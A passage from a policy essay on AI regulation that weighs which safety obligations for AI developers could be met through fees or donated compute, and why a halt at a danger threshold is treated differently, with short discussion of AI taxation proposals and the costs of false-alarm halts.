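| Routine tests | Yes, above a compulsory minimum | Outsiders run the minimum first, and the price rises with the danger they find |
| Routine reports | Yes, through a daily fee for lateness | The developer still has to file, and file truthfully |
| Compute for safety research | Yes, in chips | Outside safety researchers get the chips |
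| Stopping at a danger threshold | No | The regulator limits the cost of the halt in other ways |

A quarterly summary that arrives a week late does little harm, so a daily fee is enough. Reports of serious incidents need a firm deadline, because another developer may be about to make the same mistake.

A developer that does less safety research than required should make up the shortfall in chip time, so that those chips don't go into capability research. If it had to use 100 million chip-hours for safety research but had good projects for only 60 million, it could give outside researchers 48 million, or 1.2 for each of the 40 million it didn't use itself. The extra fifth would discourage it from giving up its own research too easily.

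A halt at a danger threshold is different because it applies only after tests have found a severe danger, and a partial halt may not prevent any of the harm. The regulator could still make the halt cheaper for the developer by letting it keep selling its older models, or by paying it a fixed sum for each day that an official review runs late. The payment would compensate the developer for the delay without giving it permission to go ahead.

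Economists who favor taxes would draw the line elsewhere. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, along with higher electricity bills. They single out violations of rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, as possibly unsuitable for taxation. They want taxes to supplement other rules, so their view doesn't require selling exemptions from a halt, but it allows a tax on the risk that remains. Weil's punitive damages after a near miss would also put a price on catastrophic risk.

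In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful system has the same effect as an order to withdraw it, because revenue is all the developer gains from releasing the system. But a real company might release a dangerous model at a loss to stay ahead of its rivals, so the tax might not stop it where an order would.

Several developers object to an unconditional duty to stop. Like the AI Futures Project's adjustable risk limit, the release clauses in company policies depend on what rivals do, so no developer can buy an exception. But they allow a company to continue after its own tests indicate that it has crossed a threshold.

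The threshold may also be wrong. If one halt in five is a false alarm and each halt costs $100 million, false alarms cost developers an average of $20 million per halt. A quick retest by a second team would reduce that cost, as long as the developer stayed halted until the result came in.
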